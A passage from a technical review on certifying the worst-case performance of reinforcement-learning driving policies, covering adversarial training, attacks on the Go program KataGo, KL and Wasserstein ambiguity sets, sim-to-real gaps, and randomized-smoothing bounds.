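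The second number should not be higher than the first if both adversaries are the worst possible, because an adversary with a limit of 0.05 can use any attack that stays within 0.03. So if the same policies faced both, the adversary with the looser limit missed attacks that the other found. Results varied a lot between training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

The adversary in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* could interfere in at most five of the 30 steps. DARRL completed 48%, 42% and 35% of its turns at limits of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. A policy trained with a safety constraint and no adversary did better, completing 68%, 48% and 39%. DARRL was already weaker without an attack, completing only 82% of its turns, but its training against constant disturbances still seems to have given it little protection against a few well-timed ones. The paper's new method completed 96% of turns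 at a limit of 0.05 but only 61% at 0.07.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned largely by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) nevertheless trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by being good at Go in general, and human experts could learn to use the same strategy unaided.

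Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the earlier attack.

Go should be an easier case than driving because its rules are exact, the game is truly zero-sum, and there is no gap between the simulator and the real game. If repeated adversarial training left large weaknesses in Go programs, a developer has little reason to assume that it has removed them from a driving policy.

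### Adversaries that stop aiming for the minimum

In both papers that tested DARRL, the adversary earns reward only for safety failures such as crashes. This makes the game general-sum, meaning one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium does not guarantee any minimum performance for the policy against other adversaries.

Suppose that in the merge game only cutting in can cause a crash. An adversary rewarded for crashes always cuts in, the policy learns to always yield, and neither side gains by changing. The policy earns 40 at this equilibrium, but it would earn only 20 against a driver who dawdles.

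ADV-0's check on its proxy shows the same effect in simulated traffic. When attacks were selected only for collisions, they caused crashes in 57% of runs, and the policy's return was 34.6. When they were selected with the usual proxy, low return, they caused crashes in only 51% of runs, but the policy's return fell to 29.9, partly because more runs failed without a collision, such as by leaving the road. Selecting for collisions is therefore better for testing a claim about crash rates but worse for testing one about return, and either search may have missed a worse attack.

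Mei and colleagues steer the adversary towards survivable scenes. They count a scene as solvable if their rule-based expert completes at least 85% of the route without a crash. Retraining the generator cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining scenes came just as close to a crash, with the average shortest time to collision still about 0.58 seconds.

Restricting the adversary to solvable scenes is sensible for training, but a policy's minimum performance over those scenes can only be equal to or higher than its minimum over all scenes. Real traffic includes crashes that no driver could avoid, and a bound over solvable scenes leaves them out. A developer could separately estimate how often they happen. The definition of "solvable" is also imperfect, because the expert whose survival defines it knows in advance where every other vehicle will go.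 Some scenes that the expert survives may be impossible for a driver without that knowledge, while a more skilled driver might survive some that the expert fails.

Even ADV-0, which keeps the zero-sum objective, trains better with an adversary weaker than the worst case. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated return produced worse policies than sampling at a temperature of 0.1, probably because constant extreme attacks overwhelm a policy early in training. So it makes sense to test a policy against a harsher adversary than the one it trained against.

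### How much a failed attack proves

One can reasonably argue that a policy that survives many strong and varied attacks is probably robust, even without a proof. Nie and colleagues have some evidence for this. They tested ADV-0-trained policies against four kinds of attack, three of which were not used in training. Average returns were between 44.6 and 45.7, compared with 36.8 to 38.3 for policies trained on replayed traffic. Three of the four attacks build on the same motion-prediction network, so they may miss the same failures. But the fourth was the hand-written rule, and the policies still averaged 45.4 against it.

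How much such a result proves depends on how often the search would succeed if a serious weakness existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some permitted adversary can push the return below 20, and a search then fails to find one. The developer's estimate should fall to about 9% if the search finds such an adversary 90% of the time when one exists, but only to 33% if it finds one half the time.

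It is hard to know how often the adversary's search finds a policy's faults. The Go program KataGo, even after long self-play training, was still open to a strategy that people could later carry out by hand. A developer could estimate this rate by planting known faults in a policy and counting how many the search finds, although natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a provable defence for two-player competitive games. It treats robust training as a search for a Nash equilibrium, described above, and proves a lower bound on the trained agent's performance against any opposing policy. The bound applies in full only if training has reached the equilibrium, and it covers only opponents who play the game as modelled. The developer of a driving policy would have to show that training had reached the equilibrium, which means measuring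 exploitability, and there is no practical way to do that exactly in a game as large as driving.

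## Whether the real world lies inside the set the bound covers

Even an exact worst-case value covers only the worlds in the ambiguity set. If the car drives in a world outside the set, the theorem is still true but does not bound that car's performance. Any such bound therefore needs the containment assumption, that the real world lies inside the set. How plausible that is depends on the set's shape and size.

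### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Most ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every model within a given radius of a reference model under a chosen measure of distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field of that name, which studies ambiguity sets, to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's set contained every distribution with that mean and variance, including many implausible ones. A ball has the advantage that its radius can shrink as evidence accumulates.

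For driving, the natural reference model is the traffic prior. A KL ball of radius $\delta$ contains every world that satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,P_{\text{prior}})\le\delta.$$

In any world inside the KL ball, events that the prior produces can become more or less frequent, but no new events can appear. KL divergence ignores how similar two events are, so if the prior produces 5-metre gaps between cars but never 4.9-metre gaps, the ball excludes every world with 4.9-metre gaps. The prior therefore has to be a smooth model rather than the recordings themselves. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that a KL ball around the raw data points has zero probability of containing a continuous true distribution.

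Swapping the order of the two distributions, so that the limit applies to the divergence from prior to reality, gives a different set. This set can include worlds with events the prior never produces, and with a radius of 0.1 nats those events can account for up to 9.5% of all trips. But it excludes any world where something the prior produces never happens.

A Wasserstein ball measures distance as the cost of moving probability:

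$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\Pi}\big[c(x,x')\big].$$

Here $\Pi$ is a way of pairing trips drawn from $P$ with trips drawn from $Q$, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of turning one trip into the other, such as the average distance in metres between the neighbouring car's two paths. Shifting that path by 10 centimetres on every trip has an average cost of 0.1 metres, and so does shifting it by 100 metres on one trip in 1,000. A ball with a radius of 0.1 metres therefore contains both a slight change to all traffic and a rare event unlike anything in the prior. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) point out in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* that the new distribution can include outcomes that the reference distribution does not produce. The ball leaves out changes that are both large and frequent. The designer's choice of $c$ determines which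 changes count as large, and a cost in metres would treat a red traffic light and a green one as identical.

Robust Markov decision processes, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui set out in 2005, draw a small set around each step instead of one ball around the whole trip. For every state $s$ and action $a$ there is a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state, and the worst case follows from working backwards one step at a time:

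$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]\Big).$$

The operator in ADV-0's equilibrium theorem has the same form, with a penalty for divergence instead of a limit. The choices at different steps are independent, which makes the calculation manageable but also means the set includes worlds in which every step goes badly. Suppose the prior gives a neighbouring car a 0.1% chance of braking hard at each step, and the sets allow 0.2%. Over 90 steps, the chance of at least one hard braking rises from 8.6% to 16.5%. Real drivers have fairly stable habits, but these sets include drivers who change theirs at whatever moment hurts the policy most. A limit of 0.1 nats per step allows a total divergence of up to 9 nats over the 90 steps. The sets still exclude any state the model doesn't describe and any world that exceeds the limit at even one step.

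### A bound that needs no trained adversary

For the KL ball, there is a valid lower bound that uses only trips simulated with the prior. Fix a policy, and let $J$ be its return on one trip. For any number $\tau$ above zero, define a tilted prior that gives more weight to bad trips:

$$P_\tau(x)=\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(x)\,e^{-J(x)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}\big[e^{-J/\tau}\big].$$

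KL divergence is never negative, so the divergence from reality to this tilted prior is at least zero. Writing it out gives

$$0\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\|P_\tau)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\|P_{\text{prior}})+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[J]}{\tau}+\ln Z.$$

If the first term on the right is at most $\delta$, rearranging yields the certificate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[J]\ge-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}\big[e^{-J/\tau}\big]-\tau\delta.$$

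This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which Kuhn and colleagues derive in its general form. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) uses the same formula with the sign reversed to bound a cost from above. Every $\tau$ gives a valid bound, and the best $\tau$ gives exactly the policy's worst-case value over the ball. The tilted prior has the same form as ADV-0's ideal adversary, but here it appears only in the proof, so the bound doesn't require training it or showing that training has converged.

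For example, suppose a trip earns 50 points without a crash and 0 with one, the crash rate under the prior is 1%, and $\delta$ is 0.1 nats. The bound is 4.5 at $\tau=1$, 39.4 at $\tau=100$, and 46.0 at the best $\tau$, about 23. The average return under the prior is 49.5, so the best bound is only 3.5 points lower. With the same divergence and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty in the ADV-0 formula would be about $44V_{\max}$. The ADV-0 formula is so much looser mainly because its factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 here, counts the divergence again at every step, whereas this bound counts it once for the whole trip.

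The average of $e^{-J/\tau}$ is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on rare bad trips. At $\tau=23$, the 1% of trips with a crash contribute 8% of that average, and at $\tau=5$ they contribute more than 99%. If the crash rate under the prior is one in a million, a simulation of 100,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing no crash. When it contains none, the formula gives a bound of 50, as if crashes were impossible, although the true worst-case value is 49.4. A proper certificate would allow for unseen crashes. With no crash in 100,000 trips, the crash rate under the prior is below 4.6 in 100,000 with 99% confidence, and allowing for a rate that high lowers the bound to 49.0.

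### What a small radius does to rare crashes

An expected return of 49 out of 50 sounds safe, but it allows a crash on 2% of trips. The certificate is much weaker as a limit on crashes than as a limit on return. If the crash rate under the prior is $p$, the highest rate $q$ in a KL ball of radius $\delta$ solves

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\delta.$$

| Crash rate under the prior | Highest rate at 0.1 nats | Highest rate at 0.01 nats | Radius at which the rate can double |
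|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 2.7% | 0.0039 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.38% | 0.000039 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 0.16% | 0.00000039 nats |

In the bottom row, a radius of 0.1 nats lets crashes become about 12,000 times as frequent. The simulated car in that row is 10,000 times safer than the one in the top row, but its guaranteed maximum crash rate falls only from 8% to 1.2%. This is because divergence grows with the logarithm of the change in an event's frequency, weighted by how often the event occurs after the change. Making an event 10,000 times as common adds $\ln(10{,}000)$, or 9.2 nats, on the trips where it happens. If those are 1% of trips, the total is about 0.09 nats.

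*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) identifies the radius at which such a bound becomes uninformative. A world in which the rare event always happens lies $-\ln p$ nats from the prior, which is 13.8 nats for a crash with a probability of one in a million. Any smaller radius excludes that world, but ruling out a doubling of the crash rate requires a radius below about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. No one is likely to know the distance between simulated and real traffic that precisely.

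Checking such a radius would also take as much driving as measuring the crash rate directly. If the real rate is two in a million and the prior's is one in a million, each real trip gives about 4 in 10 million nats of evidence for the difference on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take roughly 12 million trips, which is enough to estimate the crash rate without any model. A KL ball can therefore support a useful claim about average return but is a poor basis for certifying that crashes are rare.

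Replacing KL divergence with another distance helps only somewhat. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) explains that KL divergence limits only the average of the log-ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, while rare events require control of all its moments. The paper uses Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and puts more weight on large ratios. One member is equivalent to the chi-squared distance, the average squared relative difference in probability. A chi-squared radius of 0.1 lets a one-in-a-million crash rate rise to about 0.03%, which is far below the 1.2% that the same KL radius allows but still about 300 times the original rate.

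Capping the ratio itself would bound the real crash rate, because if nothing is more than twice as likely on the road as in the prior, crashes are at most twice as likely too. But Birrell and colleagues consider such a cap untenable in many applications, since it rules out a real distribution with a heavier tail than the model's. Data on the tail are also scarce. In their example of 124 battery lifetimes, very few batteries failed unusually early or late.

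Wasserstein balls have a different problem with rare events. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved, for classifiers and a finite set of data points, that when the radius $\epsilon$ is small enough, the worst-case failure rate is the original rate plus $\epsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the smallest shift that turns a success into a failure. For larger radii, that sum is an upper limit. If the closest near miss between two cars would have become a crash had the other car been half a metre nearer, a radius of one centimetre allows the crash rate to rise by up to two percentage points. Limiting the increase to at most one crash per million trips would require a radius of half a micrometre.

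Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity is a fault. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) gives an example in which a Wasserstein set raises the probability of an extreme event from 1% to 8.5%. Adding a KL term to the distance cuts this to 4.79%, which makes plans based on the set less cautious. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) argues for Wasserstein sets over KL sets for rare events, because the resulting decisions hold up when such events occur. A planner who has to act every day may reasonably prefer the smaller set, but shrinking the set helps a certificate only if the real world is still inside it.

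### Cases that strain the assumption

A prior that models only vehicles that follow roads gives zero probability to a mattress falling off a lorry or a horse getting loose on a motorway. Because such events do happen, the KL divergence from reality to the prior is infinite, however rare they are, and no finite $\delta$ is correct. The developer can avoid this by mixing into the prior a broad distribution that gives such events a small probability. If the mixture gives an event a probability of one in a billion and the true probability is one in 100,000, the event adds less than 0.0001 nats to the divergence. For this to work, the simulator must be able to produce the event, so someone must have thought of it.

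*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* limits its guarantee to events that are rare but plausible under the prior, and explicitly excludes "out-of-domain anomalies". Its proof also uses the prior in place of real traffic, which in effect sets the radius to zero. Training limits the divergence between the adversary and the prior, but does not affect how far the prior is from real traffic.

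In ADV-0's model, the other vehicles' paths are also the only source of randomness. Even a perfect traffic model would therefore leave out a camera blinded by low sun, a failing brake or a patch of ice. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a method for moving driving policies from simulation to a real car, covers more of the system. Its guarantee subtracts separate penalties for errors in labelling the camera image, errors in carrying out the policy's commands, and differences between simulated and real observations. The last penalty assumes that the total variation distance between the observations is at most $\delta$, and it grows in proportion to $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $10{,}000\delta$, so the guarantee is useful only if $\delta$ is very small.

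Other drivers react to the car, so the distribution of real traffic depends on the car's policy. A more cautious policy leaves larger gaps, so more drivers cut in, and a more assertive one may make others brake. A radius measured with one policy may therefore not hold for the next, and adversarial training keeps changing the policy. A recording shows how people responded to whoever was driving at the time. Log replay can't capture how they would react to a different policy, as Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) note in *RLFTSim*.

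Learned simulators do respond, but they can learn the wrong causes. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that brakes for an obstacle the recording car could not see, so the log contains the braking but not the reason. A model trained on many such logs may learn that cars sometimes stop for no reason, and in simulation it produces abnormal stops and unsafe interactions. More recordings of the same kind would not correct this, because the missing information never reached the sensors.

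The containment assumption can fail in a new place even when the simulator is accurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between something simulated and its real counterpart, from domain shift, a difference between two data distributions, such as training and deployment data. A flawless simulation of San Francisco has no simulation-to-reality gap there, but it is still the wrong model for Naples. The assumption has to cover both differences. A new road map alone can make the KL divergence infinite, because the new city's junctions never appear in the old data. A developer can avoid this by loading the new map into the simulator and assuming only that drivers behave similarly on it, which may be reasonable for a neighbouring city but is doubtful for a country with different driving habits.

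Traffic also changes over time, for instance when electric scooters become common, so a radius measured last year may be too small today. With total variation or Wasserstein distance (using an ordinary distance as the cost), the developer can add the drift to the old radius. If real traffic was within 0.02 of the model in total variation last year and has moved by at most 0.01 since, it is now within 0.03. This doesn't work for KL divergence, because the total can be much larger than the sum of the two divergences when the changes involve events to which the model assigns very low probability.

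### Whether the radius can be measured

The KL divergence between two models is easy to measure because a computer can calculate the probability of any path under each model. This is how Nie and colleagues could report a divergence of 0.27 nats between their adversary and the prior. For the real world, we have only sampled paths, not their probabilities, and *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that in general samples are not enough to estimate KL divergence accurately.

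A certificate needs a finite upper limit on the divergence, and recorded trips alone cannot provide one. Suppose one real trip in a million contains something the prior rules out, so the true divergence is infinite. A fleet that records 10,000 trips has a 99% chance of recording no such trip. Its data would then look the same as data from a world without such events, so no method can reliably return a finite limit in one world and an infinite limit in the other. Any finite value of $\delta$ therefore depends on an assumption about unrecorded events.

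Samples cannot even prove that reality is very far from the model. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on KL divergence cannot be large if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts the limit at the logarithm of the number of samples, or about 14 nats for a million samples. This limit matters less for certificates, because a proven distance of even one nat would show that a radius of 0.1 is too small.

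Wasserstein distance is more promising in principle, because with enough independent real samples, a ball of suitable radius around their empirical distribution contains the true distribution with high confidence. But the number of samples required grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe a scene. With ten such quantities, halving the radius takes roughly 1,000 times as much data, and describing a single car's path over eight seconds takes more than ten numbers.

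Some researchers measure the gap separately for each state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator over the whole state space, with a stated probability. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) demonstrates a related method on a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. A pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so sampling its state space densely is practical. A junction with a dozen road users has a much larger state space, and no equation describes how the other drivers will behave.

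Traffic researchers do score simulators for realism, most often with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives the start of a recorded scene and generates 32 continuations. For features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge, the benchmark sorts the simulated values into bins, 20 per feature in Ahmadi and colleagues' description. It then checks how much probability the simulator gave to what the real vehicles did, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. The rule-based simulator SUMO scores 0.653, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). RLFTSim, the simulator that Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned on this score, reached 0.7867, the highest in their comparison, with its closest rival at 0.7861. (The benchmark's weights have changed over the years, so scores from different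 papers are only roughly comparable.)

It is tempting to read 0.79 as 79% of the way to reality, but the score is not a distance. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes it as based on the approximate negative log-likelihood of recorded human driving under the simulator. On average, that quantity obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\ln P_{\text{sim}}\big]=H(P_{\text{real}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{real}}\|P_{\text{sim}}),$$

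where $H$ is the entropy of real traffic, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Because $H$ is unknown, a log-likelihood can show which of two simulators is closer to reality but not how far away either one is. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, since nobody can predict exactly what drivers will do. The benchmark also scores features separately and averages over time, and an event with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 32 continuations.

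A higher score doesn't guarantee more realistic collision rates. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a simulator trained on 52 days of human driving had the best score in the comparison, 0.755, but it had a worse collision rate than the self-play policies, which scored 0.68 and 0.725. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that scores have levelled off partly because the metric is flawed.

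Collision rates give a rough idea of the smallest defensible radius. Wang and colleagues report collision rates of 5.5% for SMART and 4.7% for CAT-K, two learned simulators, and an off-road rate of 12.5% for both. Some of this may come from inaccurate vehicle outlines or maps. But if about 5% of simulated scenes contain a collision and almost no real ones do, that difference alone puts the real world at least 0.05 nats from the simulator. Their correction reduces collisions by 31%, which would still leave more than 0.03 nats. Both figures are some 100,000 times the radius needed to keep a one-in-a-million crash rate from doubling. The radius must cover this difference even though the simulators err by crashing too often, because it doesn't distinguish a model that is too dangerous from one that is too safe.

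### Whether some such assumption is unavoidable

Nie and colleagues defend their assumption as "a necessary condition for data-driven simulation approaches". This defense is largely reasonable, because any conclusion about the road drawn from simulation alone needs a premise that links the two. Engineers rely on similar premises when they test a scale model in a wind tunnel. Stating the premise is also better than leaving it implicit, as most benchmark results do.

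Some link between the simulator and the real world is necessary, but that doesn't mean the one ADV-0 assumes holds. Engineers can check wind tunnel results against aircraft that have already flown, and over decades they have learned when those results apply to real flight. For traffic simulators, the evidence so far consists mainly of realism scores, which are barely affected by the rare events that matter most for safety. Other assumptions could also provide the link. A developer could instead assume that real traffic is within some stated distance of the prior, or include sensor errors, and accept a weaker guarantee in return.

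A certificate can also rest on real trials rather than on simulation alone. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that an earlier method, which assumes a limit on the gap between simulation and reality, is valid only if that limit is correct, and that a cautious limit widens the certificate. Their own certificates remain valid with any simulator, however poor, because only real trials count as evidence. Their method therefore requires running real trials on a fair sample of the conditions the certificate covers.

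When there are too few real trials to estimate the distance, a developer can still report how large it may be before a claim fails. In the earlier example, with 50 points for a trip without a crash and a simulated crash rate of 1%, the expected return stays above 45 as long as reality lies within 0.14 nats of the prior. That statement is true whatever the actual distance is, and a sceptic who believes the distance is 0.5 nats can see that the 45-point claim has no support.

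## Methods that bound the worst case from below

Because a trained adversary gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value, a lower bound has to account for every permitted disturbance, including those no search has tried. Four families of methods do this: Wasserstein adversarial training, randomized smoothing, reachability analysis and formal verification. They protect against different kinds of disturbance, and only some can cover the behaviour of other drivers.

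### Making the search for the worst case solvable

Sinha and colleagues certify performance over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ by letting the adversary change the reference trips in any way it likes and charging it for the size of the change. Let $x_0$ be a reference trip, $x$ an altered version, $J(x)$ the policy's return on it and $c(x,x_0)$ the cost of the alteration. For a penalty $\lambda\ge0$, define

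$$\phi_\lambda(x_0)=\min_x\big(J(x)+\lambda\,c(x,x_0)\big).$$

It follows that $J(x)\ge\phi_\lambda(x_0)-\lambda\,c(x,x_0)$ for every alteration. In any world inside the ball, the cheapest pairing of real trips with reference trips costs at most $\epsilon$ on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[J]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\phi_\lambda(x_0)\big]-\lambda\epsilon$$

Every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and for continuous returns and costs the best $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case.

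The formula still contains a minimum, and a search that misses it makes the bound too high. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by choosing a large penalty. If the slope of $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the cost is squared distance, then any $\lambda$ above $L/2$ makes the expression inside the minimum bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that gradient descent finds from any start.

For example, suppose moving a neighbouring car $x$ metres closer changes the return from 50 to $25+25\cos x$, and $x=0$ on every reference trip. Here $L=25$, so the smallest penalty that guarantees the penalised return is bowl-shaped is 12.5. The bound at radius $\epsilon$ is then $50-12.5\epsilon$. At a radius of 0.1 square metres (a shift of about 32 cm on every trip), the bound is 48.75 and the true worst case is 48.76. At a radius of 4 square metres (a shift of two metres on every trip), the bound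 is 0, although the true worst case is 14.6.

A penalty of 5.7 would give exactly 14.6 at the larger radius, but the expression then has a hump at $x=0$ with a dip on each side. A gradient search that starts from the reference trip stops there because the slope is zero, and it returns a false bound of about 27. The method is therefore reliable for small changes but loses its guarantee for large ones, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the inner problem had the right shape for 98% of the training images, but when they allowed larger changes, it had the wrong shape for more than 10%.

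The networks also have to be smooth. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. They therefore use a smoother activation. Their training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

The certificate needs an error term to extend from a sample of data to the distribution behind it. This term depends on how many different functions the network could represent. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and leave it out of their plots. A narrower certificate, for worlds near the test sample itself, holds without the term. Both certificates hold for any smooth network, however it was trained, but training on the worst changes improves the certified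 number.

Driving fits these conditions poorly because a crash makes the return jump, so its slope has no limit. A developer could phase in a 10-point crash penalty smoothly over the last 10 centimetres of the gap between two cars. The slope would then change at a rate of up to about 6,000 points per square metre, and the method's own penalty would have to be at least 3,000. At that penalty, a shift of 1.8 cm on every trip lowers the bound by about one point.

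Sinha and colleagues applied the idea to a control task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole for up to 400 steps. During training, they altered each new state in the direction that hurt the policy. They then tested the robust policy and an ordinary one under changed physics. With a heavier pole, the robust policy lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With stronger gravity, they lasted 399 and 190. These are test results without a certificate. The policy was a table over 450 combinations of angle and angular speed, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the approach would work for traffic.

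### Searching a learned space of environments

Changing raw data by a small distance rarely produces a realistic new situation. DRAGEN, the method in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021), therefore searches a learned space. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it, to compress each training environment. DRAGEN then changes these numbers to make the environment harder, and adds the rebuilt environment to the training set. The Wasserstein ball now lies in the compressed space, where a small step might narrow the opening of a mug.

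DRAGEN keeps only part of the guarantee. The derivation above requires the policy's true cost, but the simulator provides no gradient for it, so Ren and Majumdar substitute a second network that predicts the cost. They claim a bound only for the predicted cost. Extending it to the true cost would require a limit on the prediction error everywhere in the ball, including in environments that nobody has simulated.

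The predictor may also err in the unsafe direction, by underestimating the cost of the worst environments. DRAGEN limits how quickly the predicted cost can change across the compressed space, and Ren and Majumdar note that the predictions probably span a narrower range than the true costs. In their grasping task, the true cost takes only eleven values, so it must jump between them and cannot satisfy any limit on its rate of change.

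Three policies trained with DRAGEN picked up 95% to 97.5% of 40 household objects with a real robot arm, compared with 82.5% to 85% for policies trained without extra objects. Many driving simulators also lack usable gradients, so a driving version of DRAGEN would probably need a cost predictor too and would lose the guarantee in the same way.

### Hiding small disturbances in noise

Randomized smoothing works with a policy of any size and needs no access to its internals. At every step, the car's computer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation before passing it to the policy. If an attacker shifts the observation by much less than $\sigma$, the policy receives values that the noise alone could easily have produced, so its behaviour cannot change much on average.

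Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a guarantee for a whole trip. Suppose the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, where success can mean reaching any chosen return. Let $B$ be the total size of the disturbances, calculated by squaring the size of each one, adding the squares over the trip and taking the square root. Then

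$$\Pr(\text{success under attack})\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The formula comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. Of all events with probability $p$ under the noise, the one whose probability falls most after a shift is that the noise stays below some threshold along the direction of the shift. The right-hand side of the formula is that event's probability after the shift. An attacker targeting a moving car has more options, because it can watch how the noise has affected the trip so far and use that to time its next disturbance. Kumar and colleagues proved that this does not weaken the guarantee, because in the worst case the attacker does as well by using its whole budget on one number in the first observation.

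The table gives the highest failure rate that the formula allows.

| Total disturbance | Normal failure rate 1% | Normal failure rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $B=\sigma$ | 9.2% | 0.009% |
| $B=2\sigma$ | 37% | 0.29% |
| $B=3\sigma$ | 75% | 4.0% |

Even at $B=\sigma$, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to 87 in a million. A developer can certify an average return by applying the formula to every level of return and combining the results. Kumar and colleagues estimate the probabilities used in the formula from 10,000 noisy runs. For graded scores, they lower each estimate by 1.4 percentage points to allow for sampling error at 95% confidence.

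A disturbance of size $u$ at each of $T$ steps has a total size of $u\sqrt{T}$, so long trips use up the budget quickly. Suppose an attacker can shift a measured position by 10 cm at every step of a 30-second drive with ten steps per second. The total is $0.1\times\sqrt{300}$, or 1.7 metres, so reaching even the first row of the table requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane. The policy can average several readings to remove some of the noise, but it will still drive less precisely than it would without noise.

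In the video game Pong, Kumar and colleagues found that their bounds were useful for a single point, which takes around 100 steps, but did not scale to a full game. For single-point Pong and the cart-pole task, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average reward against any attack was higher than the undefended policy's measured average against one practical attack. The smoothed policy also did much better under attack than its guarantee, but they could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

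### Certified rewards on a simulated highway

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied smoothing to Highway, a simple driving environment. The policy observes 25 numbers, which give the position, velocity and a presence marker for each of five vehicles, including its own. At each of up to 30 steps, it chooses to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or make no change. The reward favours high speed, the rightmost lane and avoiding crashes. An attacker can shift the 25 numbers at each step by a limited total amount.

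CROP offers three lower bounds on the return. The first bounds the average return, using the limit that noise places on how fast that average can change. If returns lie between 0 and 30, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker can shift each observation by 0.01, the bound is 13 points below the unattacked average, nearly half the full range. Wu and colleagues call this bound too loose for practical use.

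Their second bound covers a percentile instead. With the same numbers, the median return under attack is at least as high as the 29th percentile of unattacked noisy returns. This bound is usually much tighter because it depends on the returns the policy actually achieves. But unlike the guarantee of Kumar and colleagues, neither bound covers an attacker that adapts during the trip, because both proofs assume that the attacker fixes its disturbances in advance.

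The third bound comes from a search and does cover such an attacker. At each state, CROP averages the network's estimated value of each action over 10,000 noisy observations. It uses the gap between the best action and each alternative to compute how large a disturbance must be before the policy could choose that alternative. It then follows every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause and records the lowest return. The search takes exponential time in the worst case and ran for up to five days in some experiments. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only ten of Highway's 30 steps. With five actions, there are about 10 million possible sequences over ten steps and nearly $10^{21}$ over 30.

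On Highway, Wu and colleagues compared the bounds with the rewards that nine differently trained policies earned under a gradient-based attack. The rewards never fell below the certified bounds, as expected if the bounds are correct. The search gave the tightest bound, followed by the percentile bound, and the bound on the average was much looser. For two of the training methods, a clear gap between the certified bound and the reward under attack remained at high noise levels. As in Pong, either a loose bound or a weak attack could explain the gap.

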